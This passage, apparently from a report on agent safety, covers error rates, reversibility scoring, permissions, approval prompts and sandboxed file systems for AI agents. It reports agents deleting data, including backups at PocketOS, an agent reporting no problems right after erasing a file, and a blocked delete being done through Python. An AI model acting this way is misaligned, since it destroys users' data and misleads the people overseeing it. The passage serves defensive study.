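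A test of 10,000 runs has a 99% chance of missing an error that occurs once in a million runs. Showing with 95% confidence that the error rate is below one in a million requires about three million runs without an error, 400 times as many as in the whole study by Qu and colleagues.

The average of ten errors a day holds even if the errors are not independent. All copies of the agent have the same weights and therefore the same weaknesses, so errors may come in clusters, for example after an update to a popular tool.

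The copies also don't learn from each other. If a company retrains its agent after an accident, every vehicle in its fleet can benefit. But an in-context learner stores the lesson only in the log of the copy that had the accident, so every other copy can still make the same mistake. To prevent this, someone has to add a warning to every copy's prompt, change the weights or remove the dangerous option.

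### Substitutes for the theory's assumptions

Most of the safe learning algorithms described earlier receive a numerical cost for each action. A command line usually reports only whether a command ran, so a successful deletion looks like any other success. Zhong and colleagues mention an agent that reported no problems right after erasing a file.

*POLAR* (2026) replaces the missing signal with a table in which people or software have marked how each tool call can be undone. It calculates a score between 0 and 1 from these entries, where w is a weight assigned to the entry:

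| How the call can be undone | Score |
|---|---|
| Another call reverses it exactly | w |
| Another call makes up for part of it | w × (1 − share lost) |
| It is reversible within some limit | w if the limit still holds, otherwise 0 |
| It uses something up for good or has an effect outside the system | 0 |

With a weight of 1, a booking that the agent can cancel for a 10% fee scores 0.9, and an email it has sent scores 0. The score measures how reversible an action is, not how much harm it does, so even an unimportant email scores 0. Like the anytime constraints described earlier, the score only works if somebody has listed the consequences correctly.

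For a coding agent, the closest equivalent to a known safe policy is usually to read without changing anything. Permissions can enforce this. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends giving an agent that investigates a failure an account that can read logs and settings but can't change them. Telling the agent not to write isn't enough, because the destructive command is still available. Blocking particular commands is also unreliable. Zhong and colleagues note that an agent that can't use the usual delete command can delete the same file with a line of Python.

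Separate accounts for live data and backups would have limited the damage at PocketOS by preventing one mistake from destroying both copies. They don't make the agent less likely to delete something.

The mentor-based guarantees depend on the agent recognising unfamiliar situations and asking for help. Current agents partly do this when a target is ambiguous, but much less when an action is dangerous. With approval prompts, the agent doesn't decide when to ask, because the harness requests permission for every action of a certain kind.

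Users can become careless if they see too many of these prompts. Ji and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that Claude Code users approve 93% of them. Most requests may well deserve approval, but Zhong and colleagues report that people often approve everything without looking or turn the prompts off. Unlike the mentors in the proofs, an approver also has to judge the agent's command, which may not reveal its effects. A routine command to build a program, for example, could run hidden code that reads the user's passwords.

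Backups and delayed deletion make the recoverability assumption true for some actions. Zhong and colleagues go further with YoloFS, a file system that keeps an agent's changes separate from the real files until the user accepts them. It also takes snapshots so the agent can inspect each command's effects and undo them. In 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, they mistook the changes for part of the task, but the user could still reject them. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded about 99% of the time, as often as without YoloFS, and needed fewer responses from the user.

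A file system can't reverse a password leak, a bank transfer or a sent email. *Revisable by Design* (2026) argues that a better model or prompt can't make a completed action easier to undo. Developers have to change the tools, for instance by adding a way to cancel, or reorder the work so that irreversible steps come last. A travel-booking agent that reserves a new flight before cancelling the old one can still fail, but the customer keeps a ticket.
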